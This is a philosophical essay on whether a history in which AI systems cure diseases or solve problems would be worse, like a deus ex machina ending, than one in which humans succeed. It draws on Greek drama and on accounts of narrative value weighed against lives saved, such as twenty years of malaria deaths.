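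People can also take part by choosing the questions, but AI may have begun to do that too. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions its model answered, because they were so specialized or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

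In September OpenAI had announced that the same model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on it, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denied this. If the allegation was true, humans did part of that last leg, and the two mathematicians should share the credit.

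Knutzen's goal of understanding nature also gives people a more lasting part in the story, because a correct proof that nobody understands does not bring anyone closer to that goal. A computer can check every line of a proof in Lean without anyone knowing why the theorem is true. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favorite problems. If OpenAI's model proved the theorem and he spends three years working out why it holds, he may take the last step toward Knutzen's goal himself. OpenAI has said that it will fund workshops on understanding major results by AI.

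This gives people a place in the relay only while they can follow the proofs. AI systems might one day produce theories that no human could understand, even with patient teaching. Someone who counts AI systems as our heirs could then say that the team had finished the relay, provided the systems understood what they had found. Humans would have better medicines and true theorems they could not understand.

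## The objection that AI would be a deus ex machina

People could be grateful for those medicines and still feel that their history had turned into a bad play, in which the characters get into a hopeless mess and a god comes down to sort it out. Critics call this kind of ending a deus ex machina, Latin for "god from the machine", after the crane that Greek theaters used to lower actors playing gods onto the stage.

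### Why critics object to the device

The best-known example is the ending of Euripides' *Medea*. Jason has left Medea to marry the king of Corinth's daughter. Medea kills the bride and the king with a poisoned robe and crown, then kills her own two sons to make Jason suffer. He arrives to punish her, and she seems to have no way out. But she appears above the house in a flying chariot, a gift from her grandfather, the sun god Helios, and escapes to Athens.

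Aristotle criticized this ending in *Poetics*. He thought that events in a play should follow from earlier ones by necessity or probability, and that the way out of a difficulty should come from the plot itself. He made the same complaint about the part of the *Iliad* where only Athena's intervention stops the Greeks from sailing home. He did allow a god to tell the audience what happened before the play began or what will happen after it ends, since gods see everything.

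The Roman poet Horace, writing about three centuries later, was less strict. In his *Ars Poetica* he advised that no god should step in unless the knot in the plot deserves one. By this rule, a playwright should not send Jupiter to find a lost ring, but might send him to stop a war that nobody in the play can stop.

### A practical complaint and a complaint about value

People who call AI a deus ex machina often mean that it is foolish to count on it. Elsayed-Ali (2025) makes this complaint about climate change. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who imagined AI "fixing the climate", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain it. Elsayed-Ali answers that many of the technologies we need already exist, and that conflicting political and economic interests hold them back. He also doubted that very capable AI was near,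 which was easier to believe in early 2025 than it is now, but his point about politics doesn't depend on that doubt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* compares cutting emissions now with waiting for a breakthrough that makes rapid cuts possible. In its simplified scenarios, waiting leads to more than four times as much carbon dioxide, even though the breakthrough arrives. The same complaint applies to disease, since tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year although doctors have for decades had drugs that cure most cases.

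The complaint about value would remain even if the rescue worked perfectly. Suppose AI stopped the warming and cured the diseases, on time and at no cost to anyone. Someone might still think this a worse history than one in which people had solved the same problems themselves. She might argue as follows:

1. In a good plot, the resolution arises from what the characters do.
2. If AI solved humanity's main problems, the resolution would not arise from what humans do.
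3. What spoils a plot also spoils a history.
4. Therefore a history in which AI solved humanity's main problems would be worse than one in which humans solved them and fared equally well.

### Gods who don't spoil the play

Aristotle asks that the resolution arise from the plot, which need not mean from what the characters do. In *Oedipus the King*, a play he admired, a messenger brings news meant to comfort Oedipus and in doing so reveals who Oedipus really is. Oedipus did not send for him, and he comes to Thebes because an old man has died of natural causes. But the messenger had saved Oedipus as a baby, so his part in the story began long before he came on stage.

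A deus ex machina can appear without doing a story much damage. In Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, the Greeks need the bow of Philoctetes, whom they abandoned on an island years before because of his festering wound. Young Neoptolemus tricks him out of the bow, feels ashamed, gives it back and promises to take him home, though the Greeks may lose the war as a result. Then Heracles, who has become a god, appears and tells Philoctetes to go to Troy, where he will be cured. Heracles settles the outcome of the war, but the play is mostly about whether Neoptolemus will deceive a suffering man, and Neoptolemus makes that choice himself before Heracles appears.

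So a rescue does most harm to a plot when it resolves the plot's main conflict. History's main conflict is hard to identify, and Popper would have denied that it has one. If history is mainly about understanding nature, an AI system that completed physics would resolve its main conflict. If it is mainly about how people treat one another, an AI system that cured cancer would harm the plot no more than Heracles does.

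Horace's rule also makes an exception for problems that people cannot solve. Perhaps nobody could ever stop human aging without AI, for example. But people can already cure most tuberculosis, so the plot would be much worse if an AI system had to deliver pills that governments had left in warehouses. The practical complaint therefore bears on the complaint about value, because people who stop trying when they expect a rescue may end up needing AI for problems they could have solved themselves.

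A writer in Dominicana, a journal run by Dominican friars, welcomes the deus ex machina for a religious reason. The writer argues that a rescue by God is not a failure of authorship, because God is always at work deep within creation and can heal wounds that people cannot. Many Christians believe that the most important event in history was a rescue of this kind. But the argument depends on God never having been outside the story, so someone could accept it and still object to help that did come from outside.

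### Whether AI comes from outside

AI systems seem to come from within human history. People designed them and trained them on human books, proofs, conversations and computer programs. Aristotle thought that moving or removing any part of a good plot would make the whole fall apart. If you removed writing, algebra or electricity from human history, nobody would have built AI.

AI would not be a surprise either. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), a paper on generating stories by computer, adds a deus ex machina to a kitchen scene by letting a table fall from the sky and get in the way. The characters haven't planned for this, and the audience has no reason to expect it. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, and governments and companies now plan around them. The practical complaint is that people are too confident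 that AI will rescue them.

A defender of Euripides can say something similar about the chariot. Medea mentions early in the play that she is descended from Helios, and the robe and crown she poisons were his gifts to the family. An attentive audience therefore knows about her grandfather well before he sends the chariot. But the ending can still feel like a cheat, because Medea does nothing to get it. Preparing the audience answers the complaint that a rescue came from nowhere, but the characters may still have had no part in it.

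People have done much more to bring about AI than Medea did to get her chariot, though some have done more than others. The engineers meant to build it, but most of the people whose writing was used to train it did not. Some authors have sued AI companies for using their books without permission. These authors are in a worse position than the grandmother who cleared a hillside for her goats, because they object to how their work was used, while she would probably have been pleased about the olives.

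AI could also be a product of human history and still have motives foreign to us. Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI system's motives could be less like ours than an extraterrestrial's, because the extraterrestrial would at least have evolved, as we did. If he is right, we can trace every step by which people made such a system and still find that it acts for reasons no person has ever had.

A solution by AI would therefore arise partly from what humans did, and the claim that it would not is too simple. The extent would depend on the kind of AI and on what people did with it.

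### Lucky gifts in human history

We could also accept that AI would be a stroke of luck and point out that history is full of them. Plants that died about 300 million years ago became the coal that powered the Industrial Revolution. Nobody earned the fairly steady climate of the last eleven thousand years, in which people learned to farm. In 1928 a stray mold landed on one of Alexander Fleming's dishes and killed the bacteria around it, which led to penicillin.

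Outside causes have also brought trouble. Ganzeer's *For The Love Of Deus Ex Machina* defends the device partly by citing evidence that distant volcanic eruptions weakened the rains that fed the Nile, and so may have helped cause revolts in Egypt under the Ptolemies. Human history had outside influences like these long before computers, so either they had already spoiled it or it is hard to see why AI would.

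One answer is that a gift of materials differs from a gift of solutions. Coal could not power machines until people learned to mine it and build engines that burned it. Fleming's mold cured almost nobody until Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues in Oxford made it into a drug more than a decade later. Aristotle thought that "even coincidences are most striking when they have an air of design", and gave the example of a statue of a man called Mitys, which fell on Mitys's murderer and killed him. The statue's fall was luck, but it makes a good story because of what the murderer had done. Fleming's discovery was also an accident, and it makes a good story partly because he had spent years looking for substances that kill bacteria.

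AI could give people an easy way to test ideas, which would leave them as much to do as the engineers who first had plenty of coal. But it could also give them finished answers to questions they had stopped working on, and then the comparison with coal would do little to answer the objection.

Masny would not object to the luck itself, since he was troubled by the neglect in Lost Equality. But his account gives us a reason to be careful with lucky gifts. He imagines a rising history in which people slightly neglect their culture, but luck makes their lives much more pleasant. He judges it worse than a declining history in which people look after their culture exceptionally well but have bad luck.

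Improvement (2, 5, 8) and Decline (8, 5, 2) both add up to 15. If the neglect in the rising history subtracts 1 from its value, Improvement is worth 14 and Decline is worth 15. A gift from AI could lower the value of a rising history in the same way if people gave up things worth keeping because of it.

### Whether a bad plot makes a bad history

Medea is much better off with the chariot. If the ending is a flaw, it matters to the audience, who came to see a good play. People living through history are more like Medea than like her audience. A father whose daughter recovers from leukemia because an AI system found a treatment would not wish she had stayed ill until a human found one.

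Applying the rules for good plots to history would also lead us to strange judgments. Aristotle thought that the best tragedies show a change from good fortune to bad, caused by a serious mistake. He put plays in which the good end well and the bad end badly in second place, and thought that poets wrote them to please audiences too weak for anything harsher. If whatever made a tragedy better also made a history better, we ought to prefer Decline to Improvement.

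Aristotle did not expect history to have the unity of a plot. He says a historian relates what has happened, while a poet relates the kind of thing that would happen by probability or necessity. He points out that the Greeks fought the Persians at Salamis and the Carthaginians in Sicily at the same time, though the two battles did not lead to a common result. A historian of those years has to include both battles because they happened, but a playwright would need another reason to put them in the same play.

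So the claim that what spoils a plot also spoils a history is false as it stands. The objector can drop it and keep one feature of plots that does seem to matter in people's lives, which is whether success comes from the efforts of those who enjoy it. But this is the idea of merited success, so her argument now depends on whether merited success adds value to a history. Greek theater explains why the ending feels wrong to her, but her argument no longer needs it.

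The objector also has to compare the rescue with what would happen without it. Kamm's lottery winner did nothing to earn her money, but she still has a better life than she would have had without it. Suppose that without AI humanity's last period would be a disaster, and that the three periods of its history would be worth 2, 5 and 2, for a total of 9. A rescue by AI would raise the last period to 8 and the total to 15. If people achieved the same result themselves, the history might be worth 17, counting an extra 2 for the merited success. The objector can rank the rescue below the human solution, but her argument gives her no reason to rank it below the disaster.

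### Four rescues

Humans would contribute different amounts to different rescues, so the objection can be strong in one case and weak in another.

| Case | Who chooses the problem | Who finds the solution | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool made to cure a disease | Humans | Humans and AI | Humans |
| An AI system that sets its own research aims | AI | AI | Humans |
| An AI system that takes charge and treats humans well | AI | AI | AI |
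| Visitors from space who help and then leave | The visitors | The visitors | Humans |

Suppose biologists use an AI system to design a drug to cure malaria. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a real tool of this kind. Elsayed-Ali describes it as the result of years of collaboration between AI researchers and scientists, and it learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Chemists whose own malaria drugs had failed might have supplied data from which the new system learned what to avoid, in which case their work was not wasted. The objection is very weak here. People couldn't have seen bacteria without microscopes, and nobody thinks microscopes spoiled the history of medicine.

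Suppose instead that an AI system chooses its own questions. It studies a protein in hibernating bats that nobody had thought worth studying, and two years later it has a treatment for dementia. Humans still have to decide whether to test the treatment and who will pay for it, but the solution owes little to anything that dementia researchers had tried. The objection begins to hold here, though only for this part of the history of medicine. It would be weaker if something in the researchers' papers had led the system to the protein, even if none of them had seen why it mattered. The strength of the objection therefore depends less on who picks the question than on whether the answer builds on what people have done.

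The objection is much stronger if an AI system takes charge and treats humans well. Such a system would stop wars, run the economy and decide which diseases to cure first. People might disagree about all of this, but the results would be the same whether they argued, helped or did nothing. A god lowered onto the stage by crane seems wrong for the same reason, since the characters' efforts in the last act make no difference to how things turn out. The objection would apply to the course of history as a whole, because people would no longer affect what happens next in any part of it that matters much.

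Even then, the reason the system treats people well matters. In one version, researchers worked for twenty years to learn how to build AI systems that reliably care about people, and they succeeded just in time. In another, nobody knew how to do this, and the system happened to turn out kind. The first ending is partly the researchers' achievement, so it is much less like a deus ex machina than the second.

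It also matters how the system came to be in charge. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged to be let go. By ignoring his pleas, they carried out his plan. If people put an AI system in charge after a long public argument, because they knew how badly they handled certain decisions, its rule would also be partly their doing. It would be much less their doing if governments had handed over one decision after another without asking whether they should. But Odysseus had only himself tied up, and only until the ship had passed the Sirens. If the arrangement were permanent, the great-grandchildren of the people who chose it would live under a plan they had no say in.

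The objection applies best to visitors from space. Suppose they arrive in 2100, cure every disease, repair the climate out of kindness and go home. They could have brought the same cures if nobody on Earth had ever studied biology. This would be a worse ending to humanity's struggle with disease than any an AI system could bring about, because every AI system depends at least partly on people's work.

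But the visitors leave, as the gods in Greek plays do, and unlike a play, history would continue after they left. The next generation would have to settle new quarrels and work on new questions about nature itself. An AI system that stayed in charge would deal with those as well.

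## How much a better story could be worth in human welfare

If an AI system settled every quarrel, historians would have little to write about. Novels tend to begin when something disturbs the peace, and many end soon after peace returns. If a history needed trouble to have narrative value, we would have a reason to want wars and plagues. We therefore need to distinguish a good history from an exciting one before asking how much welfare a better story could be worth.

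### Good stories and good histories

Hegel says in his *Philosophy of History* that world history is not "the theatre of happiness". He calls happy periods blank pages because nothing in them is in conflict. He defines a happy person as someone whose circumstances suit her character and wishes, so she has little reason to change anything. He thinks nobody has ever achieved anything great without passion, by which he means putting your whole will into one aim and sacrificing everything else to it. He compares history to a slaughter-bench for the happiness of peoples, and asks what final aim could require such enormous sacrifices. His answer is freedom, so even he does not justify the suffering by how eventful it made history.

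Harry Lime, who sells diluted penicillin that kills children, comes closer to that view in the film *The Third Man* (1949). He says that Italy under the Borgias had war, terror and murder but produced Leonardo and the Renaissance, while Switzerland had five hundred years of peace and produced the cuckoo clock. His facts are poor, since the Swiss were among the most feared soldiers in Europe at the time and cuckoo clocks come from the Black Forest, but he is right that the Borgias are more fun to read about.

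The narrative account gives no reason to prefer the Borgias. With the earlier scores of −4 for a misfortune and 6 for a gain in wisdom, someone whose lesson fully cancels the misfortune ends with 6. Someone who gained the same wisdom from an encyclopedia, without the misfortune, also ends with 6, so nobody has a reason to seek misfortune. Kauppinen does count merited success as an extra good, but people can achieve it by compiling a dictionary as well as by surviving a war.

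Lamarque (2004), in *On not expecting too much from narrative*, gives a more general reason to distrust comparisons between lives and novels. He argues that it takes very little to make a narrative, and that many striking claims about narratives are either poorly supported or apply only to special kinds, usually literary or fictional ones. Readers can look for meaning in a girl's death in a novel because the author chose it, perhaps so that her brother could inherit the house, but nobody chose a real girl's death from malaria to advance a plot.

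Berg, in *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?*, goes further and argues that even the connections narrative philosophers value are often not worth what people give up for them. Her character Tasha is happy at a consulting firm when a colleague invites her to join a bowling league. She is terrible at first, works hard, becomes the best player on her team and meets a coach who thinks she could turn professional. Turning professional would make the better story, because her effort would lead to success, but she would lose the job, time with her friends and the pleasure of playing without pressure. Berg argues that Tasha could reasonably choose either, and that "many people are better off living worse stories".

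A defender of the narrative account can accept this, because narrative value is only one good among many and others may outweigh it. But the defender then has to say how much narrative value weighs, and some of the answers Berg collects are quite high. Kauppinen thinks that someone who has spent twelve years studying philosophy may reasonably prefer a job as a philosopher to a somewhat more satisfying life as a lifeguard, because she would otherwise have wasted those years. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks a couple who have built up a distinctive family restaurant could reasonably refuse to sell it to a chain, even for a lot of money. Dorsey is tempted to say that narrative structure is the most important element in the quality of a life.

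All these people would pay for their own stories. In a history, one generation can pay for an ending that another enjoys.

### Paying for somebody else's ending

The Russian writer Alexander Herzen was in Paris in June 1848 when the army crushed a workers' uprising, and he wrote much of *From the Other Shore* soon afterwards. He asked whether we want to condemn the people alive today to be caryatids, the stone women who hold up the roofs of Greek temples, so that others can one day dance on the floor above them. He thought that an infinitely distant goal was a trap, and that workers needed a nearer one, such as their wages or pleasure in the work. He also said that we think a child's purpose is to grow up because children do grow up, but that a child's purpose is just as much to play and enjoy being a child.

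Isaiah Berlin, a British historian of ideas who admired Herzen, took up the argument after the catastrophes of the twentieth century. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he answered the revolutionaries' saying that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Berlin replied that we can be sure only of the sacrifice. People get into the habit of breaking eggs, but the omelette never appears.

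Berlin's reply is mainly about uncertainty, so it would lose much of its force if we somehow knew that the promised benefits would come. Herzen's complaint would still apply, because if Ana scores 2 so that Clara can score 8, Ana is still made worse off for Clara's sake, however much Clara gains.

Neither argument shows that Decline is as good as Improvement. Herzen objects to sacrificing people's lives for a future they did not choose, but a mother who goes hungry to keep her daughter in school is pursuing her own goal. So someone can think Improvement is the better history and also think nobody may take food from Ana to make it happen.

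### When everyone is better off in the worse history

Masny considers a harder case, in which nobody makes a sacrifice for anyone else. He compares Improvement with a history he calls Decline+, in which the same people live at different times and every one of them is better off. With the earlier scores, Ana, Ben and Clara have 2, 5 and 8 in Improvement. In Decline+ they might live in reverse order, with Clara at 9, Ben at 6 and Ana at 3.

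Suppose that people in Decline+ let languages and works of art perish, and that this neglect is bad to degree 4. On Masny's account, Decline+ is then worth 14 and Improvement 15, so Improvement is the better history even though it is worse for everyone in it. This conflicts with the view, which many people hold, that a change must be for the better if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

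He replies that the objection is convincing only if well-being is the only thing that makes the world better. Anyone who values several things must expect one to outweigh another sometimes. He thinks a history with much more well-being and only slightly more neglect would be better overall.

This reply is consistent, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who accepts it still has to tell Ana, Ben and Clara that the world is better with a little less of what makes their lives good. It helps that their loss would save the languages and the works of art.

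The pattern account has a worse problem. Some egalitarians think that equality is good in itself, and the levelling-down objection is that blinding everyone who can see would then make the world better in one respect, although it would help nobody. Masny points out that the pattern account is open to a similar objection, because we can create an upward trend just by making early generations worse off.

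Suppose a history has three periods, each with a well-being score of 5, and each point by which well-being rises adds half a point to the total. If someone poisons the wells in the first period and lowers its score to 2, the history loses 3 points of well-being and gains 1.5 for the new rise, so its value falls from 15 to 13.5. The poisoner has made the history worse overall, but on the pattern account the harm itself also did some good. If each point of rise added more than a whole point, he would have improved the history.

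Masny's account avoids this, because poisoning people's water doesn't make their grandchildren take better care of a language. The narrative account mostly avoids it too, because poisoning a well doesn't connect anyone's effort with success. But if the survivors then worked out how to clean the water, their success would have narrative value that depended on the poisoning. A defender of the narrative account must make sure that this value is always smaller than the harm, or firefighters would have a reason to start fires in order to put them out.

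### Twenty years of malaria

Suppose AI systems could end malaria twenty years sooner than people could without them. Masny puts malaria deaths at half a million a year, so waiting for a human victory would mean 10 million more deaths. The World Health Organization has recently estimated roughly 600,000 deaths a year, most of them young children in Africa, which would bring the total to 12 million. If people steadily reduced the deaths to zero over the twenty years, either total would be about half as large.

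On the additive view, we should want the earlier cure unless a human victory is a good worth more than all the lives that cure would save. We also have no reason to wait on the pattern account, because health improves in both histories, and sooner with AI. On Masny's account, the campaign against malaria is a valuable shared project, but accepting the earlier cure would not neglect it, because the campaign would still succeed.

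The narrative account is the most likely to favor waiting, since a human victory over malaria would owe more to human effort. But the people who fight malaria want children to stop dying, and every year of delay sets back that goal, which counts against the story on Kauppinen's formula. A researcher who hid an AI system's results so that her own team could finish first would harm the children and make her own life story worse.

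Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, was the last person to catch smallpox naturally, in 1977. He recovered, later worked on the campaign against polio, and died of malaria in 2013 while the campaign was still going on. His life makes a remarkable story, but he would have been better off with a cure, whether people or an AI had found it.

It is hard to find a defender of narrative value who would let millions of people die for a better story. Masny's remark about large gains in well-being supports choosing the earlier cure, and Knutzen allows that welfare might almost always outweigh progress. Kauppinen's philosopher gives up only a somewhat more satisfying job, a far smaller loss than millions of lives. Kant comes closest, with his claim that nature wanted people to owe their happiness to themselves, but even if that is true, it doesn't follow that anyone may withhold a medicine.

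Small invented scores can make it hard to see how many lives are being traded for a better story. Suppose the last period of a history contains 80 billion good lives and scores 8, so that each point stands for 10 billion lives. The 10 million lives lost by waiting then amount to a thousandth of a point, and someone who would not accept that loss for a human victory over malaria must think the victory is worth less than that. Someone who adds 2 points to a history because people, rather than AI systems, saved it from disaster is treating that fact as worth 20 billion lives.

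### Three positions on weight

Berg borrows a dilemma from the philosopher John Christman and applies it to people who value narrative in a life. Their strong claims are implausible, and claims weak enough to be plausible add nothing to other theories. A similar dilemma arises about how much weight to give narrative value in a history. If it has a great deal of weight, it could justify millions of deaths, and if it has almost none, it may never affect what anyone should do.

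We could give narrative value no weight, use it only to break ties, or treat it as a real value with an upper limit. Three choices distinguish these positions. The last arises in the town where AI systems make the important discoveries. Suppose one of these systems could design a bridge in an afternoon, while the townspeople would need two years of argument to design their own. The AI's bridge would save everyone two minutes a day compared with theirs.

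| Weight of narrative value | Wait 20 years for a human cure for malaria? | Prefer ending smallpox by vaccination to a lucky mutation on the same date? | Give up two minutes a day to design the bridge themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Tie-breaker | No | Yes | No |
| Real but limited | No | Yes | Perhaps |

The answers assume that nothing else differs, so the townspeople don't enjoy arguing about bridges any more than whatever else they would have done.

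The simplest position gives narrative value no weight. It fits Ben Bradley's view, which Berg mentions, that judgments about the narrative of a life are aesthetic. On this position, someone who prefers the story in which vaccination ended smallpox likes it as she might like a well-made play. That may be true of some people, but others would say that they admire the vaccinators and don't much care how the story reads.

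Using narrative value only as a tie-breaker fits the evidence from the permutation test. But two real futures will almost never contain exactly the same welfare. If one extra headache in the human-directed future could outweigh centuries of shared work, it would be strange to say that the work had any narrative value. A defender could count two futures as tied whenever we can't tell which contains more welfare. With long futures, we can seldom tell, so the tie-breaker would settle some of the largest decisions people ever make.

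The remaining position is that narrative value is real and matters most once people's basic needs are met. On this view, narrative value also has a maximum, as Knutzen thinks the value of progress does. One good reason to put basic needs first is that extra comfort does less for people who already live well, so they give up less when they choose the better story. Another is that people need some health and time to have much of a story at all. A child who dies of malaria at three has had almost no chance to learn from a mistake or see an effort succeed, so even someone who cared only about narrative value would have a strong reason to want the earlier cure.

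The townspeople can reasonably choose to design their own bridge. They are healthy and well fed, and any sacrifice for the story would be their own, so Herzen would have no objection. If the old bridge were about to collapse, or an ambulance needed those two minutes, they should take the AI system's design.

It is not always clear which needs are basic. Most people would include protection from malaria, but they might disagree about a treatment that gave healthy ninety-year-olds another ten years. A sensible rule is that preserving the story should not leave people with unmet basic needs worse off. The town can then argue about its bridge while a hospital elsewhere uses every AI system it can get. Requiring that everyone's basic needs be met first is less sensible, because somebody will probably always be ill and the story might never count.

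The upper limit also makes narrative value matter less as the future gets longer. Suppose the best possible story adds 1 point. That is noticeable in a history whose welfare totals 15, but would hardly affect the comparison between two histories whose welfare runs into the thousands. Narrative value could still affect smaller choices, such as who designs a bridge, where little welfare is at stake.
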